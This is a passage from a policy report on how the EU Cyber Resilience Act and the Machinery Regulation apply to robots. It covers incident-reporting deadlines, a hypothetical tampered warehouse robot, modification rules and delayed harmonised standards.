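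The two kinds of event that require a report are actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents. A vulnerability is actively exploited if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it without the system owner's permission. An incident is severe if it harms, or could harm, a product's ability to protect important data or functions, or if it could allow malicious code to run. Mondaq's *Ready, respond, report* gives the example of an attacker who compromises the channel through which a manufacturer sends security updates.

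The reports and deadlines are:

| Report | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Early warning | 24 hours after the manufacturer becomes aware |
| Fuller notification with an initial assessment | 72 hours after the manufacturer becomes aware |
| Final report on an exploited vulnerability | 14 days after a fix or other remedy is available |
| Final report on a severe incident | One month after the 72-hour notification |

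The manufacturer files each report on a website run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The report goes to a national computer security incident response team (CSIRT), usually in the country of the manufacturer's main EU establishment. That team forwards it to its counterparts in the countries where the product is available, and ENISA normally gets a copy at once. The manufacturer must also inform affected users. A manufacturer that fails to report can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

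A manufacturer counts as aware of an attack once an initial assessment establishes with reasonable certainty that it has happened. The manufacturer must start that assessment promptly, and can count as aware before it knows the cause or the extent of the damage. According to Mondaq's *CRA Reporting Obligations*, the Act does not require staff to be on call at weekends, so the reporting period does not start while a customer's message goes unnoticed outside business hours. Aurimas Bakas, who heads the compliance company Copla, takes a stricter view in Help Net Security's *The Cyber Resilience Act clock doesn’t stop for weekends* (2026). He says a company knows about an attack as soon as a customer tells an account manager, even if its security team has not heard.

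Manufacturers do not have to report a flaw that nobody has maliciously exploited. Mondaq's *Incident Reporting Under The EU Cyber Resilience Act* adds that ethical hacking does not count as exploitation. Researchers carried out the known Bluetooth takeovers of Unitree robots, so those demonstrations alone would not have required a report. Unexploited flaws in the new robot flaw database would not require one either. The duties that start in December 2027 should help researchers more, because manufacturers will have to fix flaws promptly and have a policy for handling reports from outsiders.

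In October 2023, while the Act was still a draft, dozens of security experts objected in an open letter that early reports would give many government agencies a list of unfixed flaws, which spies or criminals might exploit. The final Act partly addresses this by letting CSIRTs delay sharing a report in exceptional circumstances. The concern is reasonable for robots because some fixes have been slow to arrive.

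### The first three months of reporting

ENISA's reporting website opened on 11 September 2026, the day the reporting duty began. Markovic (2026) writes in *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* that manufacturers have to type each report into a web form, because the first version doesn't support automatic filing. The site also doesn't yet accept voluntary reports of near misses.

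Bakas says that companies often underestimate how many old versions of their products are still in use. A maker that does not know who runs its 2021 firmware cannot warn those customers. Dan Jones, an adviser at the security company Tanium, writes in *Cyber resilience reporting* that the engineers who draft the 24-hour warning often also have to find and fix the flaw. Both men work for companies that sell related products, but their points are plausible, especially for small robot makers.

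These accounts describe the work of reporting but do not show whether reports have prevented any attacks. Better evidence may take a while, because ENISA has to produce a report on trends only every 24 months, and that report goes to a group of national authorities (copy of the Act published by Springlex, 2024).

### A warehouse robot with a new speed limit

Suppose a manufacturer sells a wheeled warehouse robot in March 2027, so both laws apply. Its top speed is 1.5 metres a second, and its scanner detects people up to 1.5 metres ahead. If it reacts immediately and brakes at 1.5 metres per second squared, it stops within 0.75 metres. An intruder then exploits a software flaw to double the speed limit. The robot now needs 3 metres to stop, so it would hit a person who steps out 1.5 metres ahead at about 2.1 metres a second.

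The events might unfold like this:

| Time | Event | Before or after the injury |
|---|---|---|
| Friday, 22:00 | The robot fails to block the intruder's change | Before |
| Friday, 22:00 | The robot records the change | Before |
| Friday, 22:01 | An alarm sounds, if someone has connected one to the log | Before |
| Saturday, 6:20 | The robot hits a worker early in the first shift | Injury |
| Saturday, 7:00 | The warehouse stops its robots and writes to the manufacturer | After |
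| Monday, 11:00 | The manufacturer confirms the attack and starts warning its customers | After |
| Tuesday, 11:00 | Deadline for the early warning | After |
| Thursday, 11:00 | Deadline for the fuller notification | After |
| The next Monday | The manufacturer releases a fix | After |
| Two weeks later | Deadline for the final report | After |
| Weeks or months later | An authority may request the logs | After |

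The protection required by section 1.1.9 offers the best chance of preventing the injury. A manufacturer could meet the requirement by enforcing the speed limit on a separate processor, like the command filter for a humanoid, but the regulation does not prescribe this design.

If the protection fails, the warehouse has more than eight hours to act on the log. A simple program could compare the speed limit with the approved value every minute and stop the robot on Friday night. But the regulation does not specify where the robot must store the log, so the intruder might be able to delete it.

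The regulation may also, less clearly, require an alarm. Where relevant, an autonomous mobile machine must have a supervisory function that alerts a remote person to dangerous situations, "present or impending", that require intervention. A doubled speed limit seems to create such a situation, but the text does not mention tampering, and many manufacturers may send alerts only for obstacles and breakdowns. A separate rule requires a light or sound when a fault in an unsupervised machine endangers people. The altered robot might not register a fault, because it would be operating within its new limit.

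The early warning in this example can arrive 85 hours after the intrusion and still meet the deadline. That is too late to prevent the worker's injury, but it could protect people elsewhere. If the intruder planned to attack a second warehouse on Wednesday, Monday's message to customers would give that warehouse two days to disconnect its robots. The manufacturer would also have to inform the machinery authorities immediately if it had reason to believe that the robot did not comply with the regulation and endangered people.

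How an intruder got into the robot affects which report the manufacturer has to file. If the intruder used a stolen password, there might be no exploited vulnerability in the product, but the manufacturer might still have to report a severe incident. After the fix, the robot has to keep a record of the new version of its safety software for five years.

### What the two laws leave out

Neither law requires an outside party to monitor a robot's behaviour continuously. Under the Machinery Regulation, a robot cannot operate while its supervisory function is off, but the regulation defines remote supervision as "non permanent", and the supervisor can work for the robot's owner.

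Most manufacturers can also assess their own robots before selling them. An independent body must take part if a safety function relies on self-evolving machine learning, but it assesses the design or the manufacturer's quality system and does not monitor the robot in use.

Neither law requires the warehouse in the example to tell the manufacturer about the attack, although other laws on workplace accidents or cybersecurity may require it to inform an authority. The machine must carry the manufacturer's name and contact details where possible, so a bystander who sees it behaving strangely can contact the manufacturer but has no direct way to stop the machine.

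These laws would also miss some misuse. Robots with self-evolving behaviour must not act beyond their "defined task and movement space", which is close to a legal duty to keep to an intended purpose. But a robot could stay within that space while carrying something it should not.

### Owners who modify a machine

An owner who changes a machine enough can take on the manufacturer's duties. The regulation calls this a substantial modification, and the change has to meet all of these conditions:

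1. It is physical or digital, and happens after the machine has been sold or put into service.
2. The manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
3. It creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk.
4. It makes it necessary either to add guards or protective devices that require changes to the safety control system, or to take extra measures for stability or mechanical strength.

Suppose the warehouse operator itself doubles the robot's speed to move more goods. If this requires a longer-range scanner and changes to the safety control system, the operator becomes the manufacturer of the modified robot and must assess the risks, prepare technical documents and declare that the robot complies. If the existing scanner and brakes could handle the higher speed safely, the change would probably not count as a substantial modification.

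The rule makes a business responsible for a dangerous change but is a poor way to detect one, because the business makes the declaration itself and generally does not have to notify an authority first. An authority could later compare the declaration with the robot's log if it had a reason to ask and the owner had not erased the log.

Private owners who modify a machine for their own use are exempt from the manufacturer's duties. A hobbyist who mounted a gun on a robot dog at home might break weapons law, but would not have to declare anything under this regulation. The exemption is understandable for someone who repairs a lawnmower, but it also covers some of the people whose changes are hardest for others to discover.

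### Standards that are still missing

The regulation requires "adequate" protection but does not specify how strong a password must be or how to secure a log. Harmonised standards are meant to supply these details. Once the Commission has published a reference to a standard in the EU's Official Journal, the law presumes that a machine built to that standard meets the requirements the standard covers. A suitable EU cybersecurity certificate can create the same presumption.

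The planned standard on protection against corruption, prEN 50742, is behind schedule. IBF Solutions notes that the delay makes it hard for manufacturers to meet the requirements by January 2027. In January 2026, a group of industry associations asked the Commission to postpone section 1.1.9 and the five-year log until 11 December 2027, when the rest of the Cyber Resilience Act applies. *Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity provisions* (2026), published by the European machine-tool association CECIMO, said that the standards were not expected until late 2026 and that the drafts were still very general about the log. Manufacturers did not know what the authorities would expect the log to contain.

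The associations estimate that compliance would cost more than €1 million for each platform, a basic design that several machines may share. About 90% of the itemised cost is for six full-time staff over two years. The estimate comes from companies that want a delay, and the Cyber Resilience Act would require some of that work anyway. Their complaint about the late standards is stronger, because without them two manufacturers could interpret the same sentence differently and build incompatible logs. But a delay would let manufacturers put new robots on the market for another 11 months without a duty to record tampering.

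Manufacturers cannot put off their risk assessments until the new standards are ready. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises them to base the assessments on current technical standards and to take the latest science and technology into account.

The main standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218:2025, which has one part for the robot and one for the complete installation. The 2025 revision added requirements on cybersecurity where it affects safety, which should encourage manufacturers to treat an altered speed limit as a safety problem. The standard is written for robot arms, including arms on mobile platforms. A wheeled warehouse robot without an arm would normally fall under ISO 3691-4, the standard for driverless industrial trucks. Following either standard creates a legal presumption of conformity with the new regulation only if the Official Journal lists the standard for that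 purpose, and only for the requirements the standard covers.
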